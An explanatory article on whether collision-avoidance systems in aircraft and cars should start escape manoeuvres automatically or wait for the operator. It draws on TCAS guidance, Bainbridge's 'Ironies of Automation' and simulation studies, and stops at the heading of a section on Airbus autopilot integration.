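# Automatic or operator-initiated collision avoidance: how the choice of mode changes what the system protects against

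## How a collision-avoidance system works and who can start the manoeuvre

A collision-avoidance system senses nearby traffic or obstacles, calculates whether a crash is likely, and then warns the person in charge or takes evasive action. Airliners have carried such systems since the 1990s, and many new cars have one. Detecting a threat doesn't prevent a crash unless somebody or something starts the escape manoeuvre. Under automatic initiation, the machine starts it, using permission that people gave before the incident. Under operator initiation, the manoeuvre doesn't start until the person responsible for the vehicle acts, whether that is a pilot, a driver, a remote pilot or a remote supervisor. The choice of mode affects how many dangerous encounters end with the right manoeuvre made in time. It also determines whether the operator carries out the escape or watches a computer do it, and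 people fail at those tasks in different ways.

The standard system in aviation is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing it after a 1978 collision over San Diego, and Congress made it compulsory for many aircraft after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for another aircraft. A resolution advisory (RA) instructs them to make a particular vertical manoeuvre at once, with a spoken command such as "Climb, climb". If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A family of successors called ACAS X is now being introduced, and European regulators approved the airliner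 version in March 2025.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the nearest equivalent in cars. A radar, a camera or both measure the gap to whatever is ahead and how quickly that gap is shrinking. When the computer predicts a crash, the car usually warns the driver and, if the driver does nothing or brakes too gently, applies the brakes itself. This is the opposite of the usual default in aviation, where TCAS in its basic form instructs the crew to carry out the manoeuvre.

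### From detection to return to course

TCAS first detects nearby aircraft by sending radio queries to their transponders, which are radios that reply automatically. It works out each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. TCAS depends on these replies, and according to the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), it issues no RA against an aircraft that does not report its altitude, however close that aircraft comes.

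TCAS next predicts whether two aircraft are at risk of colliding, based mainly on the time left before they meet. It calculates this time by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. A fixed distance would be a worse trigger because a military jet and a light aircraft at the same distance leave very different amounts of time to react.

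The system then issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, depending on altitude, and a resolution advisory (RA) 15 to 35 seconds before it. At high closing speeds, the RA sometimes comes without a prior traffic advisory.

Avoiding a collision involves deciding which manoeuvre to make and whether to start it. TCAS calculates which manoeuvre to make. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the computer projects a standard climb and a standard descent, chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, and then looks for the gentlest instruction in that direction that still gives enough. In the basic design, the crew decides whether to start the manoeuvre, so a system can be highly automated in almost every other respect and still depend on a person to act.

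After the manoeuvre, TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" and the crew returns to its assigned altitude. Returning too soon can recreate the threat. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023) built an automatic return to course for a NASA flight simulator. It waited for the all-clear message, for the last traffic warnings to leave the display, and for five more seconds.

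### Four ways to divide the work

Designers can split the job between operator and machine in four main ways.

- The operator flies or brakes on a warning. Example: an airline pilot hears "Climb, climb", disconnects the autopilot and pulls up.
- The operator triggers an automatic manoeuvre. Example: a pilot presses a button and the autopilot flies the escape.
- The machine acts unless the operator stops it. Example: a car brakes by itself, and the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator.
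- The machine acts and the operator cannot stop it. Example: an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its radio link dodges another aircraft on its own.

The first two are operator-initiated and the last two are automatic. Researchers on automation draw a similar line between management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, and management by exception, where it goes ahead unless someone objects. The boundaries between the four are not entirely firm. Smith and colleagues used three of them in one simulated cockpit. In one condition, the pilots flew every RA by hand. In another, the aircraft began to respond within one second, but the pilot could take over at any point by moving the control stick, then press a button to hand the manoeuvre back while the RA was still active.

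Control over a manoeuvre can also change mid-journey without anyone choosing to change it. For example, a remote pilot who can veto an automatic manoeuvre loses that ability if the radio link fails.

### Three moments of choice

People decide at three different times who will start the manoeuvre, or whether there will be one. The FAA guidance describes TCAS examples of each.

Designers and regulators decide years ahead when TCAS will give crews no resolution advisory (RA) to follow. Below 1,100 feet above the ground, it does not tell crews to descend, and below 1,000 feet it gives no RAs at all. It also withholds RAs during a stall warning, a windshear warning or a "Pull Up" alert for terrain, and for ten seconds afterwards.

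The crew also selects an automation mode before or during the flight. In TA-ONLY mode, TCAS still alerts the crew to traffic but issues no RAs. The FAA wants crews to avoid this mode as far as possible, but accepts it in some cases, such as an equipment fault, certain emergencies, or a take-off towards a helicopter that the crew can already see and that would trigger an unnecessary RA.

The FAA tells pilots to obey a resolution advisory immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless obeying would endanger the flight or they have the other aircraft definitely in sight and can keep clear of it. Pilots therefore still have to judge, within seconds, whether either exception applies.

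The mode someone selects an hour before an emergency can matter more than anyone's reflexes during it, though people who argue about automation tend to focus on the emergency itself.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of dangerous encounters in which a suitable avoidance manoeuvre starts in time. Four things have to go right, and coverage is the product of their probabilities:

coverage = P(on and able to act) × P(detects the threat, given that it is on) × P(manoeuvre starts in time, given detection) × P(manoeuvre is right, given that it starts in time)

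Each probability covers only the encounters that got through the previous step. EUROCONTROL's checklist for investigating an encounter covers much the same questions: whether the aircraft had a working system in the correct mode, whether the system issued an RA, and whether the pilots responded promptly and correctly. According to the same guide, a pilot who sees a threat will not necessarily avoid it. The pilot may see the other aircraft too late or misjudge its motion, or the other aircraft may turn the wrong way.

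The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two versions of a system, with identical sensors and calculations, each face 1,000 dangerous encounters. In one version, the pilot starts the manoeuvre and does so in time in 80% of detected cases. In the other, the machine starts it and does so in time in 99% of detected cases.

| | Pilot starts it | Machine starts it | Machine starts it, but is often off |
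|---|---|---|---|
| On and able to act | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Detects the threat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Starts in time | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Manoeuvre is right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coverage | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Encounters covered, of 1,000 | 686 | 849 | 670 |

Changing only the initiator covers 163 more encounters. As the last column shows, that gain disappears if the automatic version is available in fewer than about 77% of encounters, whether because pilots dislike it and switch it off or because its designers disable it in many conditions. The same break-even point applies to the last factor. An automatic system that always starts promptly but chooses the right manoeuvre less than 77% of the time does worse than the slower pilot. The case for automatic initiation therefore depends on availability and the choice of manoeuvre as well as reaction time.

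Coverage differs from safety because some encounters end harmlessly by luck, with no manoeuvre, and some timely manoeuvres fail. Studies of aircraft more often report a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it and about 62 when both did, giving risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016. The factor of 62 applies only if both aircraft respond to their RAs.

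### The time budget

TCAS allows for the pilot's reaction time in its calculations. When the computer compares a climb with a descent, it projects each with a five-second delay before the manoeuvre starts. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS II, hosted by the aviation-safety library SKYbrary, the pilot is expected to begin a 0.25 g manoeuvre (one g is the acceleration of gravity) within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. For a follow-up resolution advisory (RA), the allowance is 2.5 seconds and the manoeuvre requires greater acceleration.

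Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* that an aircraft in level flight accelerating at 0.25 g needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. With the five-second reaction time, the total is 8.1 seconds, so even a pilot who does exactly what the standard expects has not quite reached the required rate eight seconds after the RA. An aircraft already climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when it receives a "Descend" RA must first stop climbing, which doubles the acceleration time. This brings the total to about 11 seconds, and at low altitude the whole warning time may be 15 seconds.

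The delay can be longer for a remote operator. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, a 2025 comparison of avoidance methods for uncrewed aircraft, sets the delay at 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick remote pilot and 12 seconds for a slow one who may also have to talk to a controller. The table below uses those delays, and the five-second TCAS allowance, in the airliner calculation. It assumes that two aircraft are flying level at the same height and that only one manoeuvres, accelerating vertically at 0.25 g until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS issues its RA 25 seconds before the predicted closest approach and aims for at least 350 feet of vertical separation.

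| Delay before the manoeuvre starts | Separation after 25 seconds | Warning needed for 350 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (automatic) | 561 feet | 16.6 seconds |
| 4 seconds (quick remote pilot) | 486 feet | 19.6 seconds |
| 5 seconds (TCAS allowance) | 461 feet | 20.6 seconds |
| 12 seconds (slow remote pilot) | 286 feet | 27.6 seconds |

Each second of delay reduces the vertical separation by 25 feet unless the warning comes a second earlier. With a 25-second warning, the slow remote pilot falls short of the target separation. The actual shortfall could be larger, because the versions of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft use gentler climbs and descents than an airliner can make, although they add turns to compensate. The result in the automatic row is also slightly too favourable. The FAA notes that autopilots able to follow RAs may start the manoeuvre sooner than a pilot but accelerate less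 sharply.

Delay also varies between people and between occasions, which a single figure doesn't show. The same 2025 comparison also models the delay as random, using a lognormal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses) with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.5. Under that distribution, a five-second allowance is too short for about one response in four. Covering 95% of responses would take nearly 9 seconds, and covering 99% would take about 13. ACAS X handles this variation differently from TCAS. Its designers used a probability distribution of pilot delays in the optimisation instead of one fixed number.

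The same calculation of available time applies to cars, on a smaller scale. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) concerns alerts sent to cars over a mobile network. It defines the driver's available time as the interval between the first alert and the crash, minus the time the alert takes to reach the driver and the driver's reaction time. If the remaining time is below a minimum, the alert came too late. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) removes the driver's reaction time from this calculation. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres each second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react (an illustrative figure) travels 21 metres before braking begins.

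Designers could allow for the operator's delay by issuing warnings earlier, but the SKYbrary booklet notes that longer alerting thresholds, which protect more airspace, can also produce more unnecessary alerts. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines at constant speed. The further ahead it projects, the more chance the other pilot has to turn or level off as planned, and the more often the predicted collision would never have happened.

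Aircraft often climb to an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft in level flight and level off there. Leaving aside TCAS's special rules for such cases, a 25-second threshold sets off an RA only if the climb is faster than 2,400 feet per minute, since a slower aircraft levels off before the predicted time drops to 25 seconds. Adding seven seconds for an operator who needs 12 seconds instead of 5 lowers that limit to 1,875 feet per minute, so routine climbs now set off alarms. The FAA asks crews to keep below 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet for this reason.

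A system that warns early may also have too little information to choose which way to send the aircraft. Katz and colleagues show that when two aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some time apart, the best policy ACAS X can compute is to wait until it is clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. If an operator needs a long lead time, the system has to choose before that information arrives.

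Unneeded alerts then reduce coverage, because they distract pilots and erode trust, and crews who distrust a system respond late or switch it to a quieter mode. Prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but their developers concluded that false alarms in busy airspace near airports would destroy crews' trust in the system.

Starting the manoeuvre automatically saves about four seconds compared with the time TCAS allows for a pilot to respond. The designer can use that time to increase the miss distance, or to wait longer before acting and so raise fewer false alarms. However, a mistake is more serious under automatic initiation, because an unneeded manoeuvre moves the aircraft, or stops a car with another close behind, whereas an unneeded warning may only irritate the pilot.

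## What theory predicts about operators who supervise automation

If an automatic system brakes or climbs when it shouldn't, somebody has to notice and stop it, and designers usually give that job to the operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the best-known argument that people are badly placed to do it. She wrote mostly about industrial plants that run continuously, with some examples from cockpits. The irony in her title is that engineers automate a job to depend less on people, but can end up depending on them more, for the hardest part of the job, which they are then less prepared to do.

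### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers also leave operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate, so operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, and often nobody has thought much about how to support operators in doing them.

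Those duties usually include watching the machine. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) likewise listed monitoring for unexpected events first among controllers' weaknesses.

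The operator also has to take over when the machine fails. An experienced plant operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that this skill fades without use, especially the timing and size of control movements, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades.

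Even an operator with fresh skills needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way. Something has also gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. Operators take over less often when the automation is better, so they get less practice. Bainbridge therefore suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training.

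### Which of the ironies apply to a manoeuvre lasting seconds

Bainbridge also argued that monitoring a computer's decisions can be an impossible task. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator then can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

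She concludes that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning signs need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Her example is a pressurised-water nuclear reactor "rather than an aircraft", so she wasn't arguing for automatic collision avoidance. But her reasoning depends on the time available, and a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) can come 15 seconds before the closest approach. For somewhat slower failures, she thought operators could buy time with responses they had practised on a realistic simulator until they were second nature. An RA falls between these cases, since TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to begin a standard response.

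Fading attention is less of a problem in collision avoidance than in a control room, because the system sounds an alarm and the pilot doesn't have to spot the threat on a display. It still matters when no alarm is coming. For example, a crew may not notice that they left TCAS in the mode that gives no resolution advisories (RAs).

Fading skill matters a great deal if the operator starts the manoeuvre. A pilot who flies mostly on autopilot has to disconnect it and pull up by hand at the right rate, which the pilot may rarely need to do. If the machine starts the manoeuvre, the pilot's handling matters only when the machine fails or hands back control.

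A poor grasp of the situation does little harm to a pilot who simply obeys the RA, which already specifies the manoeuvre, but it does more harm to one who is considering disobeying. The problem of having to take over at the worst moment applies less to escape manoeuvres, which leave barely any time to take over, than to cars that drive themselves for long stretches and then require the driver to take control. Researchers have measured this handover in experiments.

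Bainbridge also thought it inappropriate for a computer to give instructions to an operator who merely converts them into action, because the computer could drive a more reliable device instead. She expected people following advice to react more slowly and less smoothly than people who had worked out the actions for themselves. A crew obeying a TCAS instruction to "Climb, climb" does little more than convert it into action, but the crew adds the ability to recognise the rare case in which it should disobey.

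The concern that drivers will rely too much on automation also seems weaker for short manoeuvres. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) distinguishes overtrust, a mistaken belief that a system is trustworthy, from overreliance, a mistaken decision to depend on it. A driver who relies on adaptive cruise control to manage speed gains benefits such as time to rest or look for a turning. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so the driver can't make good use of the time it frees and has no time to step in if it brakes badly. Inagaki therefore doubts that drivers would risk their lives by relying on it.

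That argument is theoretical, and it applies better to the seconds of braking than to the hours of driving before them. A driver who believes that the car will brake in an emergency might look at a phone more often throughout the journey. Japanese regulators worried about this kind of effect, and when Inagaki was writing, manufacturers there set up automatic braking to reduce the damage from a crash rather than to prevent it. If the worry was unfounded, the precaution allowed some crashes that the cars could have avoided.

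### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale to describe how much of a task a machine does. Inagaki (2003) gives a simplified version in *Adaptive Automation* and puts TCAS at level 4 and a ground-collision system for combat aircraft at level 6. The other examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
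| 1 | Gives no help | A pilot looks out for traffic unaided |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) | TCAS tells the crew to climb |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | A pilot presses a button and the autopilot flies the escape |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the operator vetoes it | A combat aircraft pulls up after its pilot fails to respond to a warning |
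| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the operator always (7), if asked (8) or if it selects to (9) | A car brakes, then displays a message |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | An uncrewed aircraft avoids traffic after losing its radio link |

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give separate levels of automation to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They do this because a single level for the whole task would hide the differences between its parts. Basic TCAS automates the first three functions, and connecting it to the autopilot automates the fourth.

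Some systems let people choose the level of automation in advance. Inagaki describes the US Navy's Aegis combat system, which has a manual mode, a mode in which the operator only has to press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave too little time to press it. An automation mode in collision avoidance is the same kind of setting, because it fixes beforehand what the operator and the system will each do.

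The scale doesn't specify which level a designer should choose. According to Inagaki, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a high degree of automation for gathering and analysing information in air traffic control, but wanted human controllers to keep most decisions. It favoured lower levels of automation for high-risk decisions. That rule would favour less automation in collision avoidance, where the risk is very high, but waiting for a person to act is also very dangerous.

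### Consent and exception

If the operator doesn't respond, the automation takes no action at level 5 (management by consent) but acts at level 6 (management by exception). This difference matters most for operators who are distracted, confused or overloaded, since they are the most likely not to respond.

The aviation researcher Charles Billings argued for what he called human-centred automation, in which the human operator keeps final authority over the machine. Level 5 meets that standard, but level 6 does not, because the machine can act without anyone approving that particular manoeuvre. Level 5 gives the operator real authority only if the operator can judge the proposal.

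Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice conflicts before they consent to an automated action. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. In every descent, either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict was in how the automation would carry out the clearance. An escape manoeuvre leaves much less time than a descent to examine a proposal, so asking for consent there could delay the manoeuvre without providing much of a check.

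Giving consent also takes effort, which the operator may be unable to spare. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, who observed in 1988 that people tend to need a computer's help most when they are least able to deal with the computer. In a 1993 laboratory study, tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it. Both points count against an escape system that waits for a pilot to press a button.

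Management by exception has a different weakness, which is the timing of interventions. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed form of air traffic control in which aircraft would largely choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They took controllers, pilots and dispatchers through the proposed rules to examine the mental work the system would demand. A supervisor in that position has little evidence early on that anything is wrong, and by the time the evidence is clear, there may be no time to act on it.

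Designers can also choose whether to let an operator override the automation. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) discusses a car that detects a driver about to move into the path of a faster vehicle. Under "hard protection", the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Under "soft protection", the wheel becomes stiffer, but a driver who turns it harder can still change lanes. Hard protection prevents more collisions when the computer is right, but it blocks safe lane changes when the computer is wrong.

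In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

In a 2025 memorandum on automated conflict management, NASA says that people can delegate authority and responsibility to a fully automated system, but that accountability must stay with people, individually or as organisations. It expects accountability to move from pilots and controllers towards the companies that run the flights.

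### An inequality for deciding who should act

Inagaki and Sheridan use probabilities to argue for machine initiation. In their braking example, if a computer judges that the traffic situation is unsafe and then finds that the driver isn't braking, the car can either warn the driver or apply the brakes.

When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, the chance that automatic braking prevents the accident is the chance that the computer detects the danger multiplied by the chance that it detects the driver's inaction. For a warning, this product is also multiplied by the chance that the driver responds properly. A warning therefore can't prevent more accidents than automatic braking if the brakes work as commanded. False alarms are equally frequent under both designs, but each one does more harm if the car brakes than if it only warns.

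Their model has no losses in it. Adding some turns it into a rule for choosing between the designs, along the lines of *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier analysis that compares people and machines by their misses, their false alarms and the cost of each. Suppose that an alarm has just gone off, and let:

- p be the chance that the threat is real
- r be the chance that the operator responds correctly in time to a real threat
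- q be the chance that the operator obeys a false alarm
- L be the loss from a collision
- F be the loss from a needless manoeuvre.

Assume for now that the machine always handles real threats correctly. The expected losses are:

if the system only warns: p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)qF

if the machine acts: (1 − p)F

The machine should act when its expected loss is the smaller one, which simplifies to:

p(1 − r)L > (1 − p)(1 − q)F

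The left side is the expected loss from collisions the operator would fail to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from needless manoeuvres the operator would have chosen not to make.

An operator might handle 80% of real threats (r = 0.8) and obey 20% of false alarms (q = 0.2). If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, the machine should act when more than about one alarm in 250 is real (p > 0.004). If 10 alarms in 1,000 are real, warning the operator leads to an average of 2 collisions and 198 needless manoeuvres, a total loss of 2,198F, where F is the loss from one needless manoeuvre. Automatic action reduces the loss to 990F. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, warning the operator is better, with a loss of about 400F compared with 999F for automatic action.

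The ratio of 1,000 matters as much as the probabilities. One way to judge it is to assume that a needless manoeuvre does harm only when it causes an equally bad collision. A ratio of 1,000 then means that one in 1,000 needless manoeuvres causes such a collision. If one in 100 does, as might be the case for hard braking in dense traffic, the threshold rises almost tenfold, to just under 0.04.

Real machines also fail. If the machine handles a real threat correctly with probability m, the condition becomes:

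p(m − r)L > (1 − p)(1 − q)F

The benefit of having the machine act is now only the amount by which it outperforms the operator. The table shows the value of p above which the machine should act, with q still at 0.2 and L still at 1,000F.

| Operator's success rate, r | Perfect machine | Machine succeeds 95% of the time | Machine succeeds 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.016 | never | never |
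| 0.80 | 0.0040 | 0.0053 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 |
| 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |

A machine that is no better than the operator should never act in the operator's place, however likely the collision. Once the machine is clearly better, further improvement has much less effect on how likely a collision must be before the machine should take over. But a machine that succeeds in 95% of encounters overall may do badly in some kinds, such as those where its sensors give poor data, and the operator may be the better choice in those encounters.

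The same arithmetic gives the value of an override. Suppose the machine handles real threats perfectly, and the operator stops a share v of its needless manoeuvres but also a share w of the necessary ones. The override reduces the expected loss only if (1 − p)vF is greater than pwL. When p is at the threshold of 0.004, the operator must be at least four times as likely to stop a needless manoeuvre as a necessary one. If one alarm in ten is real (p = 0.1), the operator must be about 111 times as likely. Few people could tell the two apart that reliably in a couple of seconds. An override is more useful if the machine sometimes chooses the wrong manoeuvre, or if drivers would switch the system off without one.

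Who should have authority can also change within a single event. Inagaki analysed an engine-failure alert during take-off. The pilot should abandon the take-off up to a speed called V1 and continue beyond it, but may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what it means and act. Allowing for false alerts, misunderstandings and the consequences of a wrong or late decision, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. If the pilot might hesitate close to V1, the computer should decide. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

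The analysis also suggested that the pilot could stay in charge throughout if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". When Inagaki and two colleagues tested this in experiments, decisions were less accurate with the clearer display alone than when authority passed between the pilot and the computer.

### How the ironies lower the operator's success rate

Bainbridge's argument affects the inequality mainly through r, the probability that an operator responds correctly in time. The operator has to notice the alarm, decide to act on it and carry out the manoeuvre properly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a practised operator's probabilities of success at these steps are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.91, which gives an r of 0.80. After years of supervising a reliable machine, the same operator's probabilities might be 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70. Together, these moderate declines reduce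 r to 0.50 and lower the threshold for automatic action from 0.0040 to 0.0016.

Automating the routine work therefore strengthens the case for automating the emergency response too, because operators who lose practice get worse at handling emergencies. Each step can be reasonable, given the operator's ability at the time. But the inequality compares the machine with the operator at their current level of skill, and a designer could instead spend money on training to raise it.

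False alarms have a similar effect. An operator who stops believing the alarm usefully ignores more false ones but also misses more real ones. If r falls to 0.50 and q to 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0019, still less than half the original. Growing scepticism is therefore, on balance, a reason to let the machine act, as long as enough of the alarms are real.

Loss of skill also matters when the operator is the backup. If the machine handles a share m of real threats and the operator rescues a share b of those it gets wrong, together they handle m + (1 − m)b. With a machine that succeeds 95% of the time, a practised operator who rescues 80% of its failures leaves 1% of threats unhandled, while an out-of-practice operator who rescues 20% leaves 4%. That is four times as many, but still far fewer than the 20% the practised operator would miss working alone. In a manoeuvre lasting seconds,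 b is probably close to zero for everyone, which would leave about 5% of threats unhandled.

Designers can reverse the order and make the machine the backup. The ground-collision system that Inagaki describes first gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system doesn't intervene, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control. Making the machine the backup makes sense because it is faster and can still act when it is too late for the pilot. Waiting for the pilot uses up time, though, and simulation can show how long a machine can safely wait.

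### What later writers made of the ironies

In 2017 Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, revisited Bainbridge's argument in a review that borrows her title, *Ironies of Automation*. He found the problems she described still unresolved and illustrated them with accidents. One, on a cruise ship, involved almost exactly the kind of oscillation Bainbridge had predicted. The captain and staff captain gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state, raised its steering limit to silence alarms, and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply and took manual control, but his corrections made the swings larger until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people.

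Strauch adds that automation can hide an operator's weaknesses until it can't compensate for them. He also points out that errors can recur even after accidents have exposed them. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airliners crashed or ran off the runway after crews failed to monitor an airspeed that they believed the automatic throttle was controlling. Bainbridge's remedy was regular manual practice, but the airline in the 2013 crash told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

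These cases show that the ironies can cause accidents, but an investigator's examples can't show how often they do, or how many accidents the same automation prevented. Strauch acknowledges that accidents became rarer over the same period. The United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, but by 2017 it had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet accident. Strauch partly credits more reliable equipment and better training, and mentions systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft. Automation can make flying safer overall even when the job of supervising it is badly designed.

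Strauch doubts that anyone will fully resolve the ironies. No designer can promise a system without unexpected faults, so the public and regulators will keep demanding a human operator, who will still have the problems Bainbridge described.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to how engineers think about operators. In their view, human factors, the field that fits work and equipment to people, has treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s, and has used training, procedures, design and automation to make them more uniform. They regard variation in what people do as an asset, because the work designers imagine always differs from the work people actually do, and somebody has to compensate for the difference. They cite a study of anaesthetists whose new monitors didn't suit heart operations. The teams worked out an elaborate routine for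 rearranging the screen before each case, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

The authority inequality is open to this objection because it reduces the operator to two numbers. But it does include part of what Hollnagel and Dekker value. An operator who obeys only 20% of false alarms departs from the instruction in the other 80%, and the factor (1 − q) counts this in the operator's favor. The inequality omits what people do outside the emergency, such as choosing a sensible mode or slowing down because the traffic looks odd.

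Hollnagel and Dekker also criticise the substitution principle, the assumption that a designer can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. They point out that Bainbridge did not address it explicitly. Parasuraman and colleagues had warned in 2000 that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In collision avoidance, r, q and F may therefore all shift once the machine takes over. Drivers may pay less attention, pilots may lose practice, and when a car brakes unexpectedly, a driver close behind may have been expecting a human response. A designer who measures these quantities before introducing an automatic system would have to measure them again afterwards.

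## What simulated encounters show about automatic responses

Near-collisions between airliners are too rare to study in large numbers and too dangerous to stage, so engineers have used simulated encounters to assess TCAS since the early 1980s. In a simulation, they can repeat the same encounter many times and change only whether and how soon the pilot responds.

### How the simulations work

The simulation starts from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they pass close to each other. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) used a model that their laboratory at MIT had built from nine months of US radar data, covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They used a computer to draw 500,000 new pairs of flight paths from the model, each lasting about a minute. They drew them by importance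 sampling, which picks informative cases more often than they really occur and then gives them less weight in the results.

A pilot response model then turns each resolution advisory (RA) into a change of flight path. The "standard" pilot responds after the delay that TCAS allows for, five seconds for a first RA and 2.5 seconds for a follow-up, and flies the follow-up at 0.35 g. The "typical" pilot's delay and force vary as they do in recorded flights. The non-responding pilot flies on as if there had been no RA.

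The computer runs each encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system and calculates the chance of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a probability because altimeters have errors. The risk ratio is:

risk ratio = Σ wᵢ P(near mid-air collision in encounter i, with the system) ÷ Σ wᵢ P(near mid-air collision in encounter i, without it)

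Here the weight wᵢ reflects how common encounter i is in real traffic. The top line counts near-collisions that the system failed to prevent and any that it caused by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have missed the other.

In the US model, about 3 in 1,000 typical encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without TCAS, or 1,500 in 500,000. Applying the risk ratios that Espindle and colleagues calculated for TCAS version 7.1 reduces that number as follows.

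| Situation | Risk ratio | Near-collisions in 500,000 typical encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond | 1.59% | 24 |
| Both have TCAS but one crew does not respond | 9.61% | 144 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% | 184 |

If one crew does not respond to its resolution advisory (RA), the risk is six times as high. Meeting an aircraft whose crew ignores its RA is only slightly safer than meeting one without TCAS.

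Risk ratios from different encounter models are hard to compare, so the useful comparisons are between cases run on the same set of encounters. In the US model, 60–75% of aircraft are in level flight, compared with 35–55% in the European model of the time. TCAS tracks climbing and descending aircraft less accurately, so the same software gets a worse ratio on the European model. Without TCAS, however, the US model had about seven times as many near-collisions per flight hour, because encounters were much more frequent.

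### How Airbus linked TCAS to the autopilot

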